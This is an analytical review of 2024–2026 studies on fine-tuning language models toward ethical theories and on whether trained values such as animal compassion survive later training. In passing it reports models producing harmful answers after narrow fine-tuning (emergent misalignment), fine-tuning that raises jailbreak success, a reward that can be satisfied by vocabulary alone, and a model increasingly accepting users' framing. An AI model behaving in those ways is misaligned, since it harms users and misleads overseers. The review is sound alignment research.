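In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open base model, on Alpaca to follow instructions. The resulting "helpful-only" model had learned to answer requests but not to refuse harmful ones. When it was tested on 240 requests from HarmBench, a safety test that covers subjects such as hacking, harassment and weapons, 92.1% of its responses were harmful.

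They then trained copies of this model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites responses according to a written list of principles. There were four such constitutions, each with ten articles:

- The consequentialist constitution judges acts only by their outcomes and counts everyone's welfare.
- The deontological one draws on Kant and forbids acts such as torture and coercion, whatever their benefits.
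- The virtuous one draws on Aristotle's ethics and asks the assistant to exercise its own good judgment instead of simply obeying.
- The subordinate one adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", so that humans set all the assistant's ultimate goals.

One request asked for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation. The helpful-only model listed more than 35 tactics, beginning with gossip and false accusations. Hermes 3, a far larger model with little safety training, then criticized and rewrote this response over three rounds for each constitution. In the consequentialist version, the assistant warns that sabotage would hurt the coworker and erode trust within the team. In the deontological version, it appeals to the coworker's inviolable dignity and adds that whether an act is right does not depend on its results. In the virtuous version, it refuses because the request conflicts with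 its own honesty and integrity. In the subordinate version, it calls the plan dishonest and unprofessional and suggests talking to a manager.

Each training example paired the original request with one of these final answers. All four answers are refusals, so the training sets differed mainly in the reasons given for refusing. The subordinate answer barely reflects its constitution, since it never mentions human authority. Hermes 3's criticisms did cover human authority, but they were not included in the training examples.

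Each copy of the model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful exchanges and half rewritten refusals. The refusals covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" copies and only one kind, either harassment or illegal acts, for each "narrow" copy.

The narrow copies also became safer on other subjects. Training on harassment requests cut the share of harmful responses on HarmBench from 92.1% to 18.5% for the consequentialist copy and 35.8% for the subordinate one, with the others in between. The researchers had removed every harassment request that touched on chemical or biological topics, yet harmful responses on those topics fell from 97.6% to between 32% and 44%. They call this effect emergent alignment. It doesn't show that the ethical theories contributed, because a general habit of refusing suspicious requests would have the same effect, and no copy was trained on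 refusals written without a constitution.

### Agreement with the matching theory

To test whether the copies had also absorbed the theories, Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements from an existing collection. Deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics had 100 statements each, and deference to authority had 60. For about half of the statements, the answer that fits the theory is to disagree, so a model could not do well by agreeing with everything. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each response as agreeing with the theory, disagreeing with it or ambiguous.

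The table gives the percentage of responses that agreed with each outlook.

| Constitution and training requests | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13 | 82 | 72 | 43 |
| Consequentialist, harassment | 32 | 84 | 76 | 38 |
| Deontological, broad | 63 | 16 | 80 | 53 |
| Deontological, harassment | 96 | 35 | 89 | 53 |
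| Virtuous, broad | 69 | 59 | 90 | 45 |
| Virtuous, harassment | 65 | 47 | 95 | 47 |
| Subordinate, broad | 30 | 25 | 42 | 33 |
| Subordinate, harassment | 79 | 60 | 89 | 68 |

Fine-tuning a model on consequentialist refusals of requests about harassment raised its agreement with utilitarianism by 23 points and lowered its agreement with deontology by 31. Fine-tuning another copy on deontological refusals of the same requests raised agreement with deontology by 33 points and lowered agreement with utilitarianism by 26. These opposite shifts suggest that training did more than make the model a generally "good assistant", which should have moved both copies in the same direction.

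The researchers summarize each copy with a measure they call its constitutional voice:

Voice = shift toward the matching theory − average shift toward the other three

For the consequentialist copy trained on harassment, this score is 23 − (−31 − 17 − 18.3)/3, or about 45. The deontological copy scored 44, the virtuous copy 9 and the subordinate copy 8.

A copy can have a positive voice without having moved toward its own theory. The broad deontological copy had a voice of 20, but it agreed with deontology exactly as often as the helpful-only model did. Its score was positive because it agreed less with other theories, especially utilitarianism, where agreement fell by 45 points. Explicit disagreement with deontology dropped from 26% to 12%, but ambiguous responses rose by the same amount.

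The virtuous constitution could barely increase agreement with virtue ethics, because the source model already agreed with it in 93% of its responses. Nearly anyone would accept statements about striving for honesty, courage and compassion.

The subordinate constitution carried over least clearly. Training on harassment raised agreement with deference by 12 points but agreement with deontology by 16. The broad subordinate copy agreed less with all four outlooks, mostly because it hedged. It explicitly rejected deference in only 5% of its responses, but it rejected the other three outlooks even less often, so the low rate doesn't show loyalty to its constitution. The whole explanation may be that the training answers never mentioned human authority.

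For the other theories, the training refusals are close in content to the general statements used in the test. The deontological answer about the coworker ends by explaining that acts are right when they conform to moral norms, not when they bring benefits, and one test statement expresses a duty to do what is morally correct without considering the consequences. Training on hundreds of such refusals therefore teaches a copy to state the theory itself. The experiment shows that a theory stated in connection with harassment carries over to abstract statements of the same theory. It could not test whether a model can learn Kantian ethics from the refusals alone, because the four training sets would be almost identical without the reasons.

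Claude's classifications may also have exaggerated the differences between the copies. When asked about perfecting their character through virtues such as courage and humility, the consequentialist and deontological copies both said yes, and each justified its answer with its own theory. Claude counted only the deontological response as agreement with virtue ethics. If Claude was judging the reasons as well as the answer, a copy could seem to reject the other theories merely because it mentioned its own. Counting only the yes and no answers would have been a useful check.

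### The persona selection model

The experiment reverses earlier work on emergent misalignment. Del Pinal and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave in many other situations. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only the behaviour in the examples, because the examples don't cover those situations.

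The persona selection model, described by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic in February 2026, offers an explanation. A base model learns to imitate many characters because it has to predict text written by and about many kinds of people. Post-training then selects one of these characters and refines it. Since a character has more than one trait, training on examples of one trait can also bring out the others.

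It may help to think of fine-tuning as an inference about who would have written the training examples:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

The last term represents how strongly pretraining favoured that character. A Kantian is much more likely than a utilitarian to refuse by appealing to inviolable dignity, so every such example shifts probability toward the Kantian, who would also say that duties hold whatever the consequences. A character that is rare or incoherent in the pretraining text would be harder to elicit, however good its principles.

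Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should judge a constitution by both its results on familiar requests and how well its effects carry over. They note that the ranking of their constitutions changed with the training data. The virtuous copy gave the fewest harmful responses after broad training (4.4%), but after training on harassment alone, its rate was 22.0%, compared with 18.5% for the consequentialist copy. That gap of 3.5 percentage points is small, each copy came from a single training run, and the significance tests treated five responses to the same request as independent, so the change in ranking is weak support for their argument.

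According to the persona selection model, training gives a language model a real disposition, but it can still play other characters, so a prompt that calls for one of them could change its answers.

The 360 statements are a weak test of this account against a simpler one, in which training just makes a theory's vocabulary and central claims more likely everywhere. Under both accounts, a copy trained on Kantian refusals would agree with Kantian statements. The accounts differ on traits that the training examples never mention. For example, the deontological constitution treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, but the answer about the coworker doesn't involve that idea. If training on examples like that one also made a copy distinguish between killing and letting die, that would be much better evidence that training had selected a character.

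### Rewards for the right verdict

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained for verdicts rather than refusals. They used 680 dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection. Each dilemma has two possible actions, and human annotators disagreed on which to choose. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and they used its choices as the correct answers for those theories. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, and the answer for the other two theories is to refuse. The answers differed between theories on 171 dilemmas. Of these, the researchers used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

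The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the response format, using equal amounts of material from each theory, An and Du trained a separate copy for each theory with reinforcement learning. The reward for a response was:

R = V + min(0.3k, 2)

V is 3 if the verdict matches the theory's label, −1 if it does not and −3 if the response gives no clear verdict. The second term rewards use of the theory's vocabulary, where k is the number of listed keywords that appear in the reasoning.

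For each dilemma, the copy wrote four responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two responses give the matching verdict with two and four keywords, a third gives the wrong verdict with seven keywords, and a fourth gives no verdict and uses no keywords. Their rewards are 3.6, 4.2, 1 and −3, averaging 1.45, so training favours the first two. Because the keyword bonus cannot exceed 2, a wrong verdict never earns more than a matching one. But if all four responses give the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the keyword bonus, so training favours responses only for their vocabulary.

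The test prompt named no ethical theory and told the model only to consider the dilemma carefully and choose the most appropriate action. A prompt that asked for utilitarian reasoning would have tested instruction-following as well as the effect of training, because GPT-4o could already argue for either theory on request, as the prompted advisers of Lyu and colleagues did. When the same neutral prompt is used before and after training, a systematic change in the verdicts has to come from the weights.

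| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue ethics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained toward utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained toward deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Fine-tuning raised the utilitarian score by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450, but the copy trained toward virtue ethics never scored above its starting point. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics, so further training could add little. That explanation would be convincing for Del Pinal and colleagues' source model, which showed 93% agreement, but An and Du's model scored 0.586, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

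The scores look more dramatic than the verdicts behind them probably were. For each theory f, An and Du calculated:

Score_f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

Here s_f is roughly the share of verdicts that match the theory's labels, the sum runs over all three theories, and τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences between their shares. If τ were 1, no model could score above 0.58, so τ must have been much smaller. With τ at 0.1, a model that matched 80% of the utilitarian labels and 40% of the labels for each of the other two theories would score about 0.96. The researchers also reported the best score each copy reached on the 50 test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then declined, so its score of 0.657 is partly due to selecting the best point in training.

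Some of the utilitarian result might come from a shortcut, always picking the second action, which requires no moral reasoning. In An and Du's breakdown of the labels, the first action was the deontological choice in 74.7% of dilemmas and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%. This 16-point gap comes entirely from dilemmas on which the theories disagree. If such dilemmas are as common in the breakdown as in the whole collection, the gap among them is about 64 points, and a model that always picked the second action would match far more of their utilitarian labels than their deontological ones. Oh and Demberg similarly found that always picking "Case 1" could look like a preference for saving more lives.

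Shuffling the options might not remove the problem. In the printed examples, the first action is the more restrained one, such as refusing to kill or to assist in a suicide, so a general readiness to act would also help. The deontological copy does not fit this explanation, because always choosing the first action would have matched virtue ethics nearly as often as deontology, yet virtue ethics came last.

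The test dilemmas, which An and Du describe as outside the training distribution, are new cases from the same collection as the training dilemmas, with the same format and with labels from the same model. The results therefore show that the effects of fine-tuning carry over to other two-option dilemmas, but not that they carry over to advice or open questions.

### Games, cars and prices

Researchers can also train moral behaviour through games, using points to define the reward. According to An and Du, Tennant and colleagues did this in 2024 with reinforcement learning in games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues designed separate rewards for different moral frameworks. For example, a utilitarian reward could count both players' points, and a deontological one could penalize betraying a partner who has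 cooperated. The trained behaviour carried over to similar games. An and Du object that the long training and the similarity of the games make it hard to tell how general the learning was, although their own test dilemmas are open to a similar objection.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o. They trained a "rational" version and a "moral" version, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. The examples calculated the best strategy from a utility function:

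U = (1 − κ) × (own expected points, given how people usually play) + κ × (own expected points if the other player used the same strategy)

The rational version had κ = 0, so only its own expected points mattered. The moral version had κ = 0.5, which also gave weight to a second term, a rough version of Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way.

In one training example, two players earn 81 points each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator earns 34. A selfish second player defects after the first cooperates, to earn 90 instead of 81. If everyone did that, a player would average 62 over the two roles, compared with 81 if everyone returned cooperation. With κ at 0.5, returning cooperation has a utility of about 65 and defecting about 57, so the moral strategy is to cooperate.

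Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time and hardly reacted to the size of the payoffs. Lu and colleagues first described the rational or moral outlook in the system prompt, but both prompted versions still cooperated often and showed little of the expected response to incentives. After fine-tuning, the rational version never returned cooperation, and the moral version did so 89% of the time.

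The change carried over only partly to the trust game, in which one player can invest money with another, who either returns part of the proceeds or keeps everything. Keeping everything always pays more, so a selfish second player should never return anything. The rational version returned money 55% of the time. It had learned to be selfish as the second player in the game it practised, but it was not consistently selfish when facing this very similar choice.

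Lu and colleagues next gave the models dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first set, a car must either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Every version, including GPT-4o without the extra training, called swerving the moral choice in every session, so these verdicts cannot show any effect of fine-tuning.

The versions differed more clearly in their answers to questions about buying a car. The models were asked to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker and to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car that saves the most lives even if that means sacrificing its passengers.

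| Model | With a family member | With a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Rational version | 20 | 88 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the rational version's answers as self-interest that responds to personal stakes, and the moral version's as a consistent rule. However, the moral version hardly differs from ordinary GPT-4o. The rational version did change, but the buyer is a passenger in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer should reject this car whoever the other passenger is. Such a buyer should also want a car that always protects its passengers, but the rational version's average for that car was 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker.

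The same problem appears in a pricing experiment, where two copies of the same version acted as competing firms for 300 rounds. Ordinary competition in this market leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the instructions encouraged undercutting, the moral firms often charged slightly less than 1.47. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the moral firms still raised prices the least. But the moral utility function favours strategies that pay well if the other firm copies them. A firm that strictly followed this function would have been more inclined to collude than a selfish firm, because two firms with the same price earn most at 1.93.

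Fine-tuning on one game therefore changed behaviour in quite different settings, but not in the ways the utility functions imply. The moral firms acted more like fair-minded sellers than like Kantian utility maximizers. This is compatible with the persona selection model, because the training examples might evoke a fair-minded character whose other habits don't follow from the utility function. Each pairing had only three pricing runs, so even the pattern is uncertain.

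### Rewards for good argument

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for the quality of its arguments, which avoided the need for correct verdicts. They reasoned that a model that argues well should also judge well. They used the 4B version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program checked that no action could fulfil both of the conflicting duties in each dilemma as formalized.

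The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. It wrote eight answers to every prompt, compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and chose the better argument in each. Training then made the model more likely to give the winning answers. Because the model judged its own answers, its standards could change along with its arguments.

The model learned a style of speaking that didn't favor any theory. Whichever theory it was defending, it used "must" and "should" much more often and words such as "because" and "even if" less often. Kantian vocabulary declined slightly in the Kantian answers. The researchers then tested the model on material from outside the training set, including the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas that An and Du had used.

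| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it did not become more independent of the user. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often. The first estimate of this increase came from the models under test. A second estimate, from a larger Gemma model that took no part in the training, was 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). Two variants of the training had similar results, but each was run only once.

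A falling flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's moral judgment has improved, or even that the model has become more consistent in general. The trained model became more consistent only in giving verdicts. When it compared arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced the flip rate on the dilemmas to 2.1% without any training, but they also led the model to accept the user's framing in 29% of posts.

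### Conduct, model size and artificial judges

Agreeing with a theory has no consequences for a model. Reblitz-Richardson found that models sometimes choose what they have judged wrong, and a copy that agrees with 96% of deontological statements might do the same. Testing Del Pinal and colleagues' copies on Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios would show whether the deontological copy keeps to the norm when breaking it is advantageous, and whether the consequentialist copy breaks it only when that helps people overall. Lu and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct with their games and prices, where the trained theory predicted behaviour least well.

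Apart from GPT-4o, the trained models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but their size may matter less than their earlier training. Del Pinal and colleagues' helpful-only model had received only basic instruction training, and An and Du began with a base model. Neither had been through the long post-training of a commercial assistant, so fine-tuning had less of an existing default to overcome. Bhatia and colleagues found that a stance from earlier fine-tuning limited how far contrary preference data could move a model. The large shifts in the Del Pinal and An and Du experiments may therefore overstate how easily a few hundred examples could redirect a finished assistant. They also do not show how long the new leaning would last through later training.

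Using a language model as a judge causes different problems in different experiments. In MoralReason, Claude decided what each theory recommends, so a high utilitarian score means agreement with Claude's idea of utilitarianism. A philosopher might reject some of those labels, for instance by arguing that utilitarianism opposes killing wounded prisoners because of the terrible effects on how wars are fought. In Del Pinal and colleagues' study, Claude interpreted the answers, which could have inflated the contrast between theories but is unlikely to have created opposite shifts of more than 20 points. The games don't need a judge because the payoffs determine the best strategy, but they define morality so narrowly that success in them is weak evidence of how a model would handle dilemmas set in a hospital or on a footbridge.

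## Tests of whether trained values survive further training

Studies by Del Pinal and colleagues and by An and Du showed that fine-tuning can move a model toward an ethical theory, but not how long the change lasts. A more direct test of depth is to train a value into a model, train the model on something else, and measure how much of the value remains. A value taught at an early stage has to last through all the later ones, and a developer's customers may add further training.

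A score after the last stage is hard to interpret by itself. Further training can improve or damage a model's general ability to answer questions, which changes its score on a test of values even if the value is unaffected. The useful comparison is with a control model that had the same later training but never learned the value:

Retained effect = score(value training, then later training) − score(control training, then later training)

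### Documents about animal welfare

The closest available test of a specific moral outlook is *Alignment midtraining for animals*, in which Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to instil compassion toward animals with mid-training documents. Both work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to consider animals' welfare. They chose this value partly because ordinary post-training rarely deals with animals, which makes the effect of added data easier to see.

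Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote 2,500 to 5,400 documents for each main experiment, using a template that picked at random from 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent institutions consider because it brings better results, without telling anyone to care about animals. In one invented memo, an urban ecologist credits a park in Singapore with displacing fewer foxes and improving crop yields nearby. The main version of the documents also claimed that empathy for other species comes naturally to AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

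Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured the effect with a 26-question version of Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), a test they helped develop. In one question, a city wants to relocate a colony of foxes from a park, and the user asks for good strategies. A language model scores each answer 1 or 0 on whichever of 13 criteria apply. For the foxes, these include whether the answer considers the animals' interests and whether it offers ways to reduce harm. An answer can mention the benefits to people without losing points, but one that refuses to discuss the subject will score poorly. Control questions test whether the model being assessed extends moral concern to things that could not plausibly feel.

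The grader was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so it may have given higher scores to models that had learned to write like it. When three models generated documents from the same template, training on Gemini's led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Such a bias could explain the difference, but so could better documents from Gemini.

### What unrelated training left behind

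Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the documents with a similar number of question-and-answer pairs that expressed concern for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each kind of material, then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | ANIMA score after documents | ANIMA score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
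| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

According to the paper's summary, the advantage of training on documents over question-and-answer pairs disappears after 5,000 samples. This does not mean that the whole effect of training on animal welfare disappears. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 samples, and the gap closed because the score for question-and-answer pairs rose faster. Part of the rise may come from better question answering, since Llama's base model, without any training on animal welfare, rose from 10.2% to between 17% and 20% after ordinary instruction training.

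In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh included the control that this comparison lacks. They trained one copy of the model on the animal documents and another on documents about urban density, then trained each on 5,000 unrelated examples. The first copy scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%. The later training had removed much of the original effect, but about 11 percentage points remained.

The animal documents also raised scores on a short test of compassion toward people, although they were not about people's welfare. The increase remained after a brief round of instruction training. The higher scores suggest that the model learned something broader than an association between animals and kind words, though many of the answers on this test were partly incoherent.

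These results do not establish that training on documents instils values more durably than training on question-and-answer pairs. The copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the other learned from 0.19 million because it was trained only on the answers in its pairs. A fair comparison would train both copies on the same number of tokens about compassion.

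### Helpfulness data and coding data

Whether a value lasts may depend on what the later training contains. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Helpfulness Hurts*, using a Llama 3.1 8B base model mid-trained on 3,000 rows of animal-compassion data. All three work at CaML, so this is not an independent check on the earlier study.

They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general instructions and responses from the software company Databricks, and another on 5,000 programming examples from the Magicoder dataset. The training settings were otherwise the same. They also trained two copies on 1,500 general or programming prompts with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that An and Du used. The scores below are for the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader.

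| Training after the compassion documents | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, coding | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, coding | 30.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness data clearly lowered the score. The helpfulness copy did worse than the model without further training on 24 of the 30 questions and better on one. The coding copy's five-point gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −5 to +15 points).

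The claim that training on coding preserves the value holds only for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on coding prompts halved the score. The two reinforcement-learning copies also had different reward models, so the gap between them may not come from the subject of the prompts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had found the opposite ranking of methods, with supervised fine-tuning greatly reducing compassion and reinforcement learning leaving it intact. Their reward model came from the same source as the one in the helpfulness condition here, so the reward model does not obviously explain the disagreement.

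The gap between the helpfulness and coding copies after supervised fine-tuning also appeared in other languages, although all the later training was in English. On 84 questions in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, the coding copy scored 48.6%, the model without further training 38.6% and the helpfulness copy 22.9%.

Seawell and colleagues go further and suggest that the model encoded compassion more deeply than general moral reasoning. They base this on a second test, Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty (MORU), which covers subjects such as caring for a relative with dementia. In an English-only run, the coding copy scored 71.9% and the helpfulness copy 46.4%. In a run that added Malay and Hindi, the overall gap disappeared, which they interpret as evidence that the reasoning advantage doesn't carry over between languages. But in that run the gap on the English scenarios was only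 2.8 points, down from 25.5 in the English-only run. Since there was hardly any English advantage to carry over, the contrast with compassion is not good evidence that compassion was encoded more deeply.

### Competition with the value, or shorter answers

Seawell and colleagues explain their main result as competition for the same internal representations. They argue that helpfulness data require a model to give opinions and advice, which changes many of the representations that carry compassion, while programming data mostly change others. They also argue that rewarding a model for pleasing users discourages it from raising animal welfare unprompted. They did not measure the model's representations, and they acknowledge that without testing a third kind of data, such as mathematics, they cannot tell whether programming data are unusually protective or helpfulness data unusually damaging.

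Some of their results suggest a more general decline. On the control questions, which reward a model for limiting its moral concern, the helpfulness copy fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding copy rose to 78%. Losing concern for animals should not make a model worse at recognizing things that cannot suffer. In a small sample, about a tenth of the helpfulness copy's answers were also garbled, while the coding copy's were not. One answer is stronger evidence of a damaged model than of a changed value. When a user in a MORU scenario asks whether a drilling project may kill microbes on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, the helpfulness copy replies that it is not "a space bot phycologist".

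Shorter answers are another possible cause. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the Dolly examples that most damage the safety training of finished assistants. The most damaging examples had the largest gradients, meaning they required the largest changes to the weights. These were mostly short-answer tasks, which trained assistants used to writing at length to reply briefly. Seawell and colleagues removed Dolly's classification tasks but kept other tasks that call for brief answers.

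Brevity can affect an answer's score because ANIMA gives credit for the considerations the answer mentions. One user asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging a cattle farm. The helpfulness copy briefly recommends culling and fencing, then covers permits and costs, and scores 0%. The coding copy lists several options, mentions the ethics of each or the difficulty of killing the animals humanely, and scores 100%. But it also suggests that culling may be the most effective immediate measure, so the two answers differ more in their reasoning than in what they recommend.

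Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* how much answer length can distort this kind of experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the damage, and the model stayed safe even when they repeated the risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model harmful again. A similar length control in the compassion experiment would show how much of the 25-point loss came from learning to write shorter answers.

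### Elasticity

An earlier theory predicts that almost any value added after pretraining will be fragile. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the cause elasticity, a tendency to return toward the behaviour learned in pretraining. The researchers, from Peking University, base their argument on data compression:

1. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a text with probability p, so a text with probability 1/8 needs 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 needs only 1. Training a model to predict its data better therefore also makes it a better compressor of those data.
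2. A model has a limited number of parameters and can't capture every pattern. To compress all its data well, it must give priority to patterns that account for the most text.
3. Most of those patterns come from pretraining, because the pretraining set is far larger than the alignment set, the data that teach the model to behave as developers want. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its metropolis before its villages.
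4. When a small third dataset disturbs the balance, the model loses much more of its fit to the alignment set than to the pretraining set.

The theorem behind the last step states that, up to a constant factor:

Change in fit to alignment data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data, where k = size of pretraining set / size of alignment set

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set changes about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues liken the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer spring, which represents pretraining, hardly stretches.

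The proof makes the strong assumption that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns account for most of the text. Ji and colleagues name this as the main theoretical limitation. The proof also assumes that one model compresses all three datasets together, whereas real training happens in sequence, and developers who fine-tune a finished model usually do not show it the pretraining data again. The theorem therefore makes elasticity plausible but does not establish that sequential training must produce it.

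### Resistance and rebound

Elasticity leads to two predictions, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, so training it back towards that behaviour should be easier than training it away. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model from its pretrained behaviour, the faster the model should return when it is trained in the opposite direction.

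To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers produced the lower loss (a smaller prediction error) in all 27 comparisons across three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. But lower loss may not mean that the model changed more easily, because the answers in the two directions came from different checkpoints and some texts are more predictable than others. Measuring each loss against the lowest achievable on the same answers would remove this problem.

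In the rebound test, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. However, some fall in the score was certain because the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour. Using later data unrelated to the trained value would test more clearly for a pull toward pretraining.

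Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced rebound in newer base models in both directions. Safe models quickly became unsafe again after training on unsafe responses, and models trained to misbehave quickly recovered after training on benign ones. They then trained models for safety on four datasets, ranging from refusals built on a single template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instruction data.

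Their theory explains this without referring to the size of the pretraining set. In its simplest form, the pull back toward the earlier behaviour is:

Rebound = −π⁺ × Σ aᵢ² + π⁻ × Σ bᵢ²

Here π⁺ is the probability of an aligned response and π⁻ that of a non-aligned one. The a's are the probabilities of each possible next token in aligned responses, and the b's are those in non-aligned responses. The squares of these probabilities sum to 1 if one token is certain and to 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. Suppose 90% of responses are aligned and non-aligned ones begin in ten equally likely ways. If every aligned response begins with the same word, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If aligned responses also begin in ten equally likely ways, it is only −0.08. By this account, a value taught through varied examples should last longer than one taught through a formula. The researchers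 could not measure these quantities in full-sized models, so the experiments support the theory only indirectly.

They also found that a value can leave a trace after it has disappeared from the model's answers. They trained models for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the scores were close to their original level, and then repeated the first training. Models that were initially trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster. Simple elasticity does not predict this trace, because it describes only a return to pretraining. The trace also means that a low score after later training does not prove that the value has been erased. Repeating the original training and timing the recovery would be a more sensitive test.

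Bach and colleagues offer mixed support for elasticity. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 high-gradient Dolly examples raised the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 2.1% to 18.4%. It also brought the model's output closer to that of its pretrained version than other Dolly examples did. Both results fit a pull toward pretraining. But 3,000 examples with moderate gradients raised the rate only to 5.8%, so the amount of later data cannot explain the difference. Nor can it explain the compassion results, in which 5,000 coding examples left the ANIMA score intact while 5,000 helpfulness examples greatly reduced it.

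### The missing test of an ethical theory

None of these experiments measured whether a model's moral reasoning was utilitarian or deontological in style. The elasticity experiments concerned safety, truthfulness, general instruction-following and the tone of film reviews. ANIMA comes closer to ethics, but a utilitarian who counts animals' suffering and a deontologist who believes in animal rights could both score highly. One of its criteria gives credit for prioritizing harm to many animals over harm to a few, but none concerns whether someone may harm one animal to save several.

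No published study appears to have trained a model toward utilitarianism or deontology, trained it further on unrelated material and then tested what remained. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances from one training stage to the next, but the stances were on topics such as immigration. An and Du tracked their models' ethical leanings only during the 150 training steps that taught each theory.

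Such a study could start with copies of a model trained toward each theory and a control copy trained on neutral material. Each copy would then receive further training on coding or general advice, with answers of matched length. Afterward, each would judge new dilemmas in paired versions that measure U and D separately. The explanations above predict different results. If elasticity depends mainly on the size of the pretraining set, the copies trained toward either theory should return toward the original default whatever the subject of the later training. If competition matters more, general advice should weaken the effects of the earlier training faster than coding does. If the compassion score fell mainly because the answers became shorter, later training on terse replies should remove a theory's characteristic reasons but leave most of its verdicts unchanged.
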